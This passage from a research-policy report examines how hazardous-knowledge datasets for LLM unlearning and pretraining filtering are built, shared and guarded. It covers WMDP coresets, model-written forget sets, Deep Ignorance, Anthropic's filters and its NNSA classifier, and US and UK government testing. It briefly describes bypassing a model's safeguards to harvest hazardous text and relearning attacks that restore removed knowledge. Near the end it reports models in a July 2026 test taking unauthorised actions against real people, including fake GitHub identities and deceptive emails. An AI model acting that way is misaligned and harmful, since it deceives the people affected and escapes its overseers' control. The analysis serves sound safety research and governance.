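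It is also uncertain how much the branching contributes. Removing all the intermediate steps lowered average utility in biosecurity from 17.8 to 14.2 but hardly changed it in cybersecurity. With RMU, the simplest version was better on both models in biosecurity. There is some separate evidence that varied wording helps unlearning last. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of the recovery of forgotten text to sentence structures that the forget set shares with harmless material, and recommends paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before using it.

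### How much text unlearning needs

The full WMDP biology corpus has 24,453 papers, but the consortium used only the first 600 in its unlearning experiments. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a random 5% of those 600, or 30 papers, was enough for unlearning. With RMU, all 600 papers lowered Zephyr 7B's biology score from 65% to 31%. Random samples of 30 lowered it to 28% on average, and the general exam score was less than one point below that of the model treated with all 600. Results were similar in cybersecurity and with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). RMU even worked with 1%, or six papers.

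The smaller sets need more passes. The researchers trained once on 600 papers, 20 times on 30 papers or 100 times on six, so the model always processed 600 papers' worth of text, but the smaller sets had less variety. More sophisticated ways of choosing the papers did little better than choosing them at random.

Pal and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model pick the words most closely related to biosecurity and discarded the rest of the text. Training on these words alone, in their original order, produced most of the effect. The treated model wrote gibberish when given passages about bacteria or vaccines. This fits the evidence from *SHRED* that RMU suppresses a whole field, since thirty papers cannot cover the facts behind 1,273 biology questions.

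Small samples have some advantages for a custodian, the body that would hold such data. Experts can read 30 papers closely, but probably nobody would read all 24,453. A custodian could also give each applicant a different sample, which would limit the damage from a leak and help to identify its source. The full corpus would yield about 800 samples of 30 without overlap. However, Pal and colleagues drew only from the first 600 papers, so someone would need to check that samples from the rest work equally well.

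A small sample can also undo unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used NPO to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr, then trained the model on 60 samples from the WMDP forget set. Its score rose to 63%, close to the 65% that Pal and colleagues measured before unlearning. With an added defence against relearning, it reached only 36%. A custodian therefore cannot assume a small extract is harmless just because most of the corpus stays restricted, at least while developers use methods as fragile as plain NPO.

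Small sets may also give less lasting protection. When Pal and colleagues trained NPO-treated models further on ordinary mathematics problems, those treated with fewer biology papers sometimes regained the knowledge faster and more fully. The size of the set made no such difference when the models were attacked with specially constructed prompts. This weakness matters most for open-weight models. A small sample also cannot be used to remove particular facts unless it happens to contain them.

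### What the generator knows and will write

A language model cannot write down hazardous knowledge that it lacks. For unlearning this is less of a problem than it sounds, because a developer only has to remove what the target model knows, and that model can write its own forget set. Xu and colleagues built a system called BiForget on this principle. They offer a mathematical argument for it:

‖g(q) − g_f‖ ≤ L · W(q, p_f)

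Here g_f is the ideal direction in which to change the model's parameters, and g(q) is the direction that the synthetic texts produce. W measures the distance between the synthetic texts and the hazardous training texts, and L is a constant. The closer the synthetic texts are to the originals, the smaller the maximum error. The researchers assume that a model's own writing is closer to its training data than another model's would be. This is plausible, but a smaller maximum error does not guarantee a smaller actual error, so the evidence for using a model's own writing has to come from the experiments.

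BiForget's results support using model-written forget sets in biology but not in cybersecurity. Its biology set worked better than the expert corpus with all three methods tested on Llama 3 8B. With RMU, it lowered the model's biology score to 27% and its general exam score by only about one point. In cybersecurity, the expert corpus worked better with all three methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, since it had originally answered 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 71% in biology. A model that knows a subject poorly can evidently leave out of its forget set some of what it can recognise in a multiple-choice test.

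Safeguards may limit the generator too. Zhu and colleagues do not mention refusals, and their requests for educational text are unlikely to trigger them. But when they had the smaller models write the textbooks, Llama's biosecurity text worked badly. With RR, it left Llama at 53% and Mistral at 49%, whereas Mistral's own text brought Mistral down to 27%. Before unlearning, Llama scored higher than Mistral on the WMDP biology test, and its Harry Potter textbook worked well on both models, so a lack of knowledge or poor writing doesn't obviously explain the result. A plausible explanation is that safeguards made Llama's biosecurity text too cautious, but nobody has tested this directly.

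One step of BiForget is to try to bypass the target model's safeguards and collect 1,000 of the resulting texts. A developer could instead use an internal version of its model without refusal training. Outsiders usually cannot use such a version of a closed model, so its owner would still control who can make the best forget sets.

Better generation also brings back the original danger, because text that a capable model writes after its safeguards have failed may be too dangerous to release. Zhu and colleagues released both their code and their data, but a textbook about tea is safe to publish. The ethics statement for BiForget warns that people might use unlearning to hide a model's biases, but it does not discuss the hazard of the texts the system produces. If the target is an open-weight model, those texts may add little risk, since anyone can query the model as it was before unlearning.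 For a closed model, they could expose knowledge that the company's safeguards normally keep from users.

Someone therefore has to read the output before release. Checking 20,000 sentences as carefully as the WMDP experts checked their biology questions would use up much of the labour the pipeline saves. It looks more practical to generate a few dozen documents and have specialists read them all, given how little text broad unlearning seems to need. No study covered here has tried this combination.

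### What a low score leaves open

All these comparisons rely on multiple-choice questions about knowledge adjacent to weapons. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which tests an unlearning method on several kinds of data, still measures the removal of hazardous knowledge this way, by accuracy on WMDP. For personal information and copyrighted text, it uses benchmarks that, unlike WMDP, supply a model retrained without the forget set, so researchers can compare the treated model with one that never learned the material.

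This gap matters more for synthetic data than for expert data. The WMDP experts chose their topics by working through how an attack might proceed. A generator that starts from "biosecurity" may produce mostly text about public health and governance, and that text could still lower the test score because RMU suppresses the whole field. A lower score therefore doesn't show whether RMU also suppressed the rare, specialised knowledge that worries experts most.

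*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often rebuild a forgotten fact from related ones, as Barez and colleagues had warned. It proposes a method that maps the connections between facts and removes enough supporting facts to break every route it finds back to the forgotten one. A forget set for this method would have to include facts that look harmless by themselves, along with a map of how they fit together. For weapons knowledge, that map could be more sensitive than any single fact in it.

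Synthetic data solves part of the access problem. It is cheap to produce, can be published, and lets developers suppress a broad field in a model that has already learned it. To remove knowledge precisely, or to remove knowledge that models reproduce poorly, developers still need expert material and someone to manage it.

### New datasets from old ones

Language models also make it easy to turn existing hazardous data into new data. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) needed conversations to train and test a more robust unlearning method. They had GPT-4o-mini generate and paraphrase question-and-answer pairs based on WMDP's biology material, and added harmful requests from two other safety benchmarks. For the retain set, they collected answers to WMDP queries from a version of Mixtral that the consortium had already treated with RMU.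 They read every answer and regenerated some to keep hazardous biology out.

Yan and colleagues made the data and code available. In their ethics statement, they say that they used only public datasets and that the hazardous text is solely for research, but the statement sets no conditions on who may obtain it. They describe the conversational set as derived from the original corpus, with the WMDP questions and answers as a reference. It is unclear how much of the set comes from the request-only papers and how much from the public questions.

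SecureBio's request form makes recipients promise not to pass the biology data on, but a recipient could argue that questions and answers paraphrased from it are new text. These may also be more useful to an attacker than the original papers, since their format is suited to training a chatbot. A custodian that wants to control such versions has to cover them explicitly in the terms of access, because it cannot rely on recognising its own sentences in a copy.

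*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, August 2026) tests whether unlearning can remove harmful uses of a concept and keep the good ones. It draws on a public dataset of harmful requests and GPT-3.5's unsafe answers, and uses none of WMDP's restricted papers. GPT-5 labelled the concept behind each request, and two graduate students checked about 15% of the labels and grouped the concepts. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless counterpart to every remaining answer. The dataset has 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign instances across 68 concepts. Cybersecurity is the largest concept, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering and disinformation.

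Pairing is meant to protect closely related harmless knowledge that the WMDP retain sets fail to protect. Kale and Harris first trained models on both halves of their data and then tried to unlearn the harmful half. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted average harmfulness on harmful requests from average helpfulness on benign ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.31 for RMU, the best of four unlearning methods, and 0.62 for a model trained only on the benign half. The test questions came from the training answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests, but it shows that a well-matched retain set is not enough to make current methods precise.

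In the same experiment, training on the two halves together raised Llama's harmfulness score from 0.08 to 0.65. Kale and Harris acknowledge that someone could misuse the harmful answers to make a model unsafe. They released the dataset publicly for research use only, with a notice stating its purpose. They wrote the benign half to exclude harmful procedures, and they also left out inherently malicious subjects such as explicit bioterrorism.

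These safeguards are modest, since people can ignore a notice. They seem proportionate for an old model's advice on fraud and disinformation, most of which people can already download from the source dataset. Applying the same method to weapons knowledge would produce a collection of dangerous answers, labelled by concept and ready for training, which would need far more protection than a notice.

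## Developers that build and keep their own filters

A company that trains its own models can decide which texts are hazardous, remove them from the training data, and keep the filter and the discarded documents on its own servers, so it does not have to give anyone a forget set. Several large developers have announced that they filter training data, but few describe the work in enough detail for an outsider to judge it. The fullest account is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team, which had no commercial model to protect, trained several models from scratch to find out what filtering does.

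### A word list and a classifier

The team's filter has two stages, so the team doesn't have to run an AI model over every document in a very large training set. In the first stage, a program searches each document for warning terms such as "pathogen". The team built the list by having Meta's Llama 3.3 70B pick out key terms from the WMDP biology corpus. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% of the documents for the main part of training passed at this stage.

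The remaining documents go to a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. The team trained it on 198,184 examples. Experts labelled the texts on hazardous and ordinary biology, and a language model labelled the general ones. The classifier estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the program discards those that score above a threshold. Filtering everything took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

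The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skips the classifier and discards every document the word list flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The weak version treats the main stage the same way but uses the classifier during annealing, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents and only 4.96% of all documents were discarded. The team replaced the discarded documents with cleared ones so that the model would still train on a normal amount of science.

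These are large shares for a subject as narrow as biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so most of the discarded text is probably harmless. This makes the discarded text less useful to an attacker, who would have to sort it again, but the model also misses a good deal of ordinary biology.

### What the filter achieved

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered one scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do far better than guessing without knowing any biology. So they made two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the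 model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

On the first test, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but kept more of the hazardous knowledge than models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on hazardous texts at right angles to their original direction. It includes the Representation Rerouting technique that Zhu and colleagues used. On the second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on the 53 general exam subjects furthest from the filtered material, or on tests of reading and common sense.

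Filtering showed its advantage when the team tried to put the hazardous knowledge back. They trained the models on two passes through the WMDP biology corpus, totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as earlier studies had reported for safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

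The attack took about 17 hours on two chips that would cost little to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands. They expect attackers to struggle most with getting good data, since even WMDP was expensive to make and a collection of truly dangerous texts would take rarer expertise. If they are right, this is a strong argument for keeping a good corpus private, but they did not test how the quality of a corpus affects the speed of relearning.

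Filtering did much less to stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. To measure this, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP biology corpus. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the abstract.

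How much this weakness matters depends on who can find the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can retrieve it, a person usually could too, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of the weakness by storing sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users.

The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP biology corpus twice, once with errors that a layperson would not notice and once with radical changes, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false texts still made the models familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

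### What the team released

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, including the unfiltered one for comparison, along with the training data and the code for filtering and testing. They withheld the documents that the filter had removed, "in an abundance of caution". They considered the overall risk low because they had worked only with existing proxy material and their models are weaker than other open-weight models.

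The main text of the paper does not specify whether the code comes with the finished word list and the trained classifier. Anyone with the complete filter could run it over DCLM, the public collection of web pages that the training text came from, and recover roughly the documents that the team held back. Someone with only the code could have a language model draw up a new word list from the WMDP corpus. Withholding the documents therefore means an attacker needs some computing time to recover them, but it does not make the texts secret. Honest researchers also have to repeat the work if they want to see which useful documents the filter removed by mistake.

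### What the companies disclose

When O'Brien and colleagues announced their results, they noted that some companies reported filtering for safety, but none explained the method, the amount of data removed or the effect on the model. Their example was gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone can download these models and test them for hazardous knowledge, but without a version trained on unfiltered data, outsiders cannot tell how much of a low score is due to the filter.

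Anthropic disclosed more in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cheapest is a list of hazardous names, which a program matches against each document. A more elaborate one uses a "canary" model that specialises in harmful text. In effect, it scores each document x as

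score(x) = loss_base(x) − loss_canary(x)

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. A high score means that the canary finds the document much easier to predict than an ordinary model does, which suggests that the document resembles the harmful material. One version of the canary learns from harmful documents through further training. A filter like this can be as sensitive as the documents themselves, since its parameters may contain what they teach.

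Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate some. A version of that model without refusal training produced the harmful examples by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules about what to flag, was also the best classifier on this test. It scored 0.96, where 1 means catching every harmful document with no false alarms. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole training set.

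The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier reduced accuracy on the harmful WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. That removed a third of the model's margin above chance, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They also tried a two-step filter that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the small classifier, but the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to rank the classifiers. A company that published only its classifier's accuracy could therefore give a misleading picture of how well its filter works.

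The effect was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but Anthropic's test model knew little about the subject to begin with. The post omits the model's size, the share of documents removed and the list of hazardous names. Readers cannot tell whether the weaker result came from a narrower filter, a different training set or something else. Chen and colleagues left tests of resistance to further training for later work.

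Researchers at Anthropic have continued to publish on filtering methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi, 2026) studies filters that work on individual tokens, which in principle would let a developer keep the harmless parts of a document that a coarser filter would discard entirely. Makers of biological models have filtered more coarsely, in some cases leaving out all virus data.

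### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks because it planned to publish the model's parameters, which it promised to do by 4 November.

Maier (2026), in the newsletter post *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises how Moonshot decided what to remove. The company noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to do this. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

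Moonshot measured the effect with its own set of recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, the previous model, solved 33.3%.

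The cuts raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The released model is less capable than a version that Moonshot did not release, but far more capable than the one the public already had.

Several factors may explain why the cuts did so little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and exploiting software does not fit that description well.

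According to Maier, Moonshot did not want an open-weight model to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it judged that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is a reasonable argument for releasing the model, but it also counts against the cuts, since defenders lose the same skills as attackers. An open model can also pose more risk than a closed model of equal ability, because a closed model's owner can monitor and block users, which nobody can do with downloaded parameters.

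Outsiders can now check part of this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June 2026. Testers could run the same test on K3.1 Pro, but they could not confirm the effect of the cuts without the version that Moonshot did not release.

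| Case | Method disclosed | Share of data removed | Effect disclosed | What outsiders can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | In detail | 8.42% in the main stage; 4.96% or 9.36% in annealing | Tests with and without filtering, including further training | Filtered and unfiltered models, code and training data |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | In outline, with six classifiers compared | Not given | 33.7% to 30.8% on harmful questions | No models or filters |
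| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Not described | Not given | Not given | The filtered models |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | The two training stages affected | Not given | 90.5% to 81% on hacking tasks | The model with the cuts |

None of the details missing from the company rows would show anyone how to build a weapon. A company could publish the share of documents it removed and the scores of two comparison models without revealing any hazardous text. Companies probably withhold these figures more for commercial secrecy than for safety, since training data is among the things they guard most closely. There are good reasons, however, to withhold a detailed list of warning terms.

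### Weighing private filters

A private filter is less likely to leak. A company can delete its own copy or restrict it to a few staff, while the WMDP consortium cannot recall the biology papers it has sent out. Secrecy may also make a filter harder to evade, because someone trying to get hazardous text into a training set could reword the text to avoid a published list.

A company can also revise its own filter more easily. When specialists identify a new danger, the company can add it to the filter the same day without drawing public attention to it. The makers of a public dataset have to announce a change to everyone who uses it, and the older version stays in circulation. But a revised filter protects only the models that the company trains afterwards.

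The argument about copies is weaker for the industry as a whole. If ten companies each gather examples of weapons knowledge to train a classifier, there will be ten sensitive collections, some better protected than others. A single well-guarded collection might be safer, but a thief could get everything in one break-in.

Companies that build separate filters also pay repeatedly for the same expertise. *Deep Ignorance* shows how much work a shared corpus can save. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biology papers to build their word list, attack their models and write the questions about abstracts, and they adapted the WMDP questions for their main tests. Anthropic also used WMDP to compare its classifiers and measure the results. Even companies that keep their filters private therefore depend on public data to show that the filters work, and several may overlook the same danger if the public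 questions don't cover it.

The most serious objection to developers keeping their own filters is the lack of an outside check. A filter can let dangerous documents through, and it can also remove material that doctors or vaccine researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues list other known problems with filtering web text, including the number of languages involved and cultural bias in deciding what is harmful. An outsider who tests the finished model may notice a gap in its knowledge but cannot tell whether the filter caused it. The developer sets the boundary between useful and dangerous science alone and usually doesn't have to explain it. Exceptions include the nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with a US government agency.

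Small developers get little from filters they cannot see. A small developer that trains a model from scratch could adapt the *Deep Ignorance* code, whose filtering took about 2,900 chip-hours and adds little to the compute needed for training. But many small developers start from someone else's open-weight model, so the original developer has already made the important decisions about its training data. Unless the original developer publishes those decisions, the small developer has to test the model to find out what it knows.

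On balance, companies have good reason to keep the hazardous texts and the detailed lists secret, but not the results. A company can withhold the texts and lists and still report how much it removed, how the removal affected the model's abilities, and how the model held up under further training.

### What developers share with each other and with testers

Companies could avoid some of the duplication by sharing filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is an obvious place to do it. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards against the use of AI for biological weapons. All the members' safety frameworks mention training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring inputs and outputs. Only some mention data filtering or unlearning, and the Forum classes unlearning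 as experimental.

The brief explains in general terms how developers can use keywords or classifiers to remove material such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. The Forum mentions the same limits as Barez and colleagues, including a model's ability to combine harmless facts into hazardous knowledge. The brief gives no word lists, thresholds or shares of data removed, and does not compare the members' filters.

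The brief is similarly general about sharing. It recommends secure networks through which AI companies, governments and others could exchange threat intelligence, such as newly observed methods of misuse. It also suggests that AI companies pass information to firms that make DNA to order, which screen orders for dangerous sequences. It lists lack of trust between organisations, legal limits, privacy and commercial sensitivity as obstacles. It does not mention a shared filter or forget set, though members may exchange such things privately.

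A common filter would save members work and might improve the weakest members' filtering. Sharing a classifier would generally be safer than sharing the documents used to train it. Developers outside the Forum would benefit only if the members also agreed on terms for giving them access.

Outside testers raise a related problem, because testing a safeguard realistically may require showing them the dangerous requests. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) touch on this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In their example, specialists write a set of harmful requests, and hired testers try to get an AI assistant to fulfil them despite its safeguards. The developer uses the time this takes to estimate how much the safeguards would deter a real attacker.

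Clymer and colleagues briefly mention that a developer might replace harmful questions with proxies to avoid creating an information hazard. If the answers to the proxy questions are available online, however, testers can look them up and submit them without getting past the safeguards, which would make the safeguards appear weaker than they are. As a solution, they consider telling testers the answers in advance, so that the only challenge is to make the assistant produce them. With real weapons questions, this would give testers the information the developer wants to protect, so it is practical only with proxies.

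Outsiders could use the same approach as a limited check on a private filter. An auditor could submit documents on related but less dangerous subjects and count how many the filter catches, without seeing the company's word list or its hazardous texts. The auditor would have to choose the documents carefully, since Anthropic's best classifier on synthetic text did not produce the best filter. The company could provide stronger evidence by training two models, one with the filter and one without, and letting the auditor test both. Few companies would pay to do this with their largest model, but *Deep Ignorance* shows it is feasible with models of about seven billion parameters.

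## Governments as holders of secret weapons knowledge

A company can hire virologists to tell it which biology texts are dangerous, but it cannot do the same for nuclear weapons because secrecy laws forbid the people who know the subject best from explaining it. In the United States, many of these experts work for the national laboratories or the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. A developer that wants to remove or detect nuclear weapons knowledge therefore depends on experts who cannot explain their judgments.

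### Secret from the moment it exists

Most American government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. The category also covers data on the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and its use in producing energy. The Department of Energy's regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) treats new information that fits this definition as classified until the department's director of classification rules on it.

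The director must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or another state, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. The rule presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret, and that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and the general effects of nuclear weapons are open.

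The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can also classify information that someone produced without a government contract, but must do so in writing and publish a notice, which need not give details. If a company had a capable model write a clear account of weapon design to use as a forget set, the government could classify the file. This is a more serious legal risk than the export-control questions that the WMDP consortium's lawyers examined.

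Leaked information does not automatically lose its classification, so a company that scrapes the web may collect classified text without knowing it. People with access to Restricted Data cannot help identify this text, because they must not confirm the accuracy or classification of anything in the open literature. The rule exists because a comment from them could do more damage than the original leak.

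This last restriction is a direct obstacle to building a forget set. The web probably contains many wrong accounts of how to build a bomb, and an expert who labelled the hazardous ones would tell an attacker which to trust, so in this field the labels can be more sensitive than the texts. Biology has no secrecy law this broad, although researchers have proposed a public board to restrict some new pathogen data.

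### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA have worked together despite these rules. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency's experts had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, trying to make it reveal dangerous information. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides began to build a defence after a year of testing.

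1. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that sorts conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless.
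4. It ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The agency and Anthropic could both examine the synthetic prompts without the agency sharing its classified information or Anthropic sharing its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

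The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, since a 5.2% miss rate on them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

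Even a far lower false-alarm rate would matter, because conversations about nuclear weapons are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and one harmless conversation in 1,000 sets off the classifier, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. The test also used the agency's own indicators and examples, so it measures how well the classifier learned them and provides little evidence about whether it would detect dangers they omit.

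Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of its real traffic. It flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system cleared by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them. Those rates would be more informative than the results of the synthetic test.

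Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic also offered "these resources" to other leading AI companies but did not specify whether they included the list of indicators. A company that wanted to check its own version would still need the NNSA's help, which the agency can probably give to only a few developers.

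### From detection to removal

The classifier detects conversations but does not remove any knowledge of nuclear weapons from Claude. Detection can be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers, but it does not protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can leave the classifier out.

The same kind of exchange could more easily produce a training-data filter than a forget set. Developers could score documents against a list of indicators and discard the worst. But the NNSA's list describes conversations, in which a user's questions may reveal intent in a way that a physics paper does not, so the agency would probably have to write another list for documents. Developers would also have to test the filter by training models with and without it, since Chen and colleagues found that their best classifier on synthetic text did not make the best filter.

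A forget set is harder for the NNSA to confirm than a set of requests because it consists of statements. When the NNSA confirms that a request is worrying, it reveals that a topic is sensitive. If it confirmed that a technical passage belonged in a forget set, it could also reveal that the passage was correct, which is what the no-comment rule is meant to prevent.

The agency could instead help to choose proxy data from open or declassified documents. The classification rule's public list of presumably open subjects could serve as a rough guide for a retain set. The success of RMU with only 30 biology papers suggests that the forget set wouldn't have to be large or contain any secrets. This approach would probably damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring fields, here nuclear engineering and medicine, which the classifier was designed to leave alone. The rule also provides for classification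 by compilation, so a well-chosen collection of open documents could itself become classified.

A removal test looks more practical. The agency could keep secret questions, test a treated model on them in a classified facility, and give the developer only the overall score. The WMDP consortium did something similar on a small scale with its 122 private questions. The government could also measure relearning by training a copy of the model on real weapons documents, which no company could lawfully do on its own. The rule covers anything electronic that contains or reveals classified information, so that copy would be classified and the agency would have to guard or destroy it.

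A single score would reveal little about the test questions. But a developer could work out what they covered by submitting many versions of a model, each with knowledge of a different topic removed, and comparing the scores. The agency could prevent most of this by limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores.

A government agency could do the unlearning itself and return the treated model. The changes to the parameters would then come from the secret texts, and someone with both versions of the model might be able to infer part of what the texts contained. The agency would need good evidence that this was impossible before releasing the parameters.

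### What government evaluators already hold

The United States has had the outline of a secret testing service for AI models since 2024. Under the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department, Energy leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and also carries out both kinds for chemical and biological threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests for a range of dangers, including biology and cyberattacks, and negotiates with companies for access to their models. Energy can brief Commerce staff on classified results if they have security clearance and a need to know. Because results can be classified, a developer may learn less from a test than it hoped. The agreement lasts five years and is not legally binding.

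In October 2024, President Biden's directive *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* went further. It gave the NNSA 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly for nuclear risks, with infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests "including using restricted data". Testing whether hazardous knowledge had been removed from a model would need much the same facilities. President Trump rescinded the directive in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The NNSA may well have kept whatever it had built, but the directive no longer requires it to do so.

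CAISI, the US evaluation centre that tested Kimi K3, does this work for the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

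Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such access would be essential for judging whether knowledge has been removed, since a model that refuses to answer can look like one that lacks the knowledge. In return, companies get information that may help them improve their products. CAISI's role so far is to examine models, not to hold a forget set for developers to use, so a developer that did badly on a test would still have to find its own data to fix the problem.

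The UK AI Security Institute has done more public work than CAISI on removing hazardous knowledge from models, partnering with EleutherAI on *Deep Ignorance*. Neither appears to publish an inventory of the hazardous material it holds, so outsiders cannot tell how much either could share.

Government custody also has risks. In July 2026 the UK institute gave models internet access and switched off important safeguards to test their hacking ability. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute is now building new network controls.

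Classified networks can also be breached. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This happened during cooperative testing. A secret forget set would probably still be safer on such a network than on a university server, but whoever stores it there should plan for theft.

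### A permanent channel for secrets

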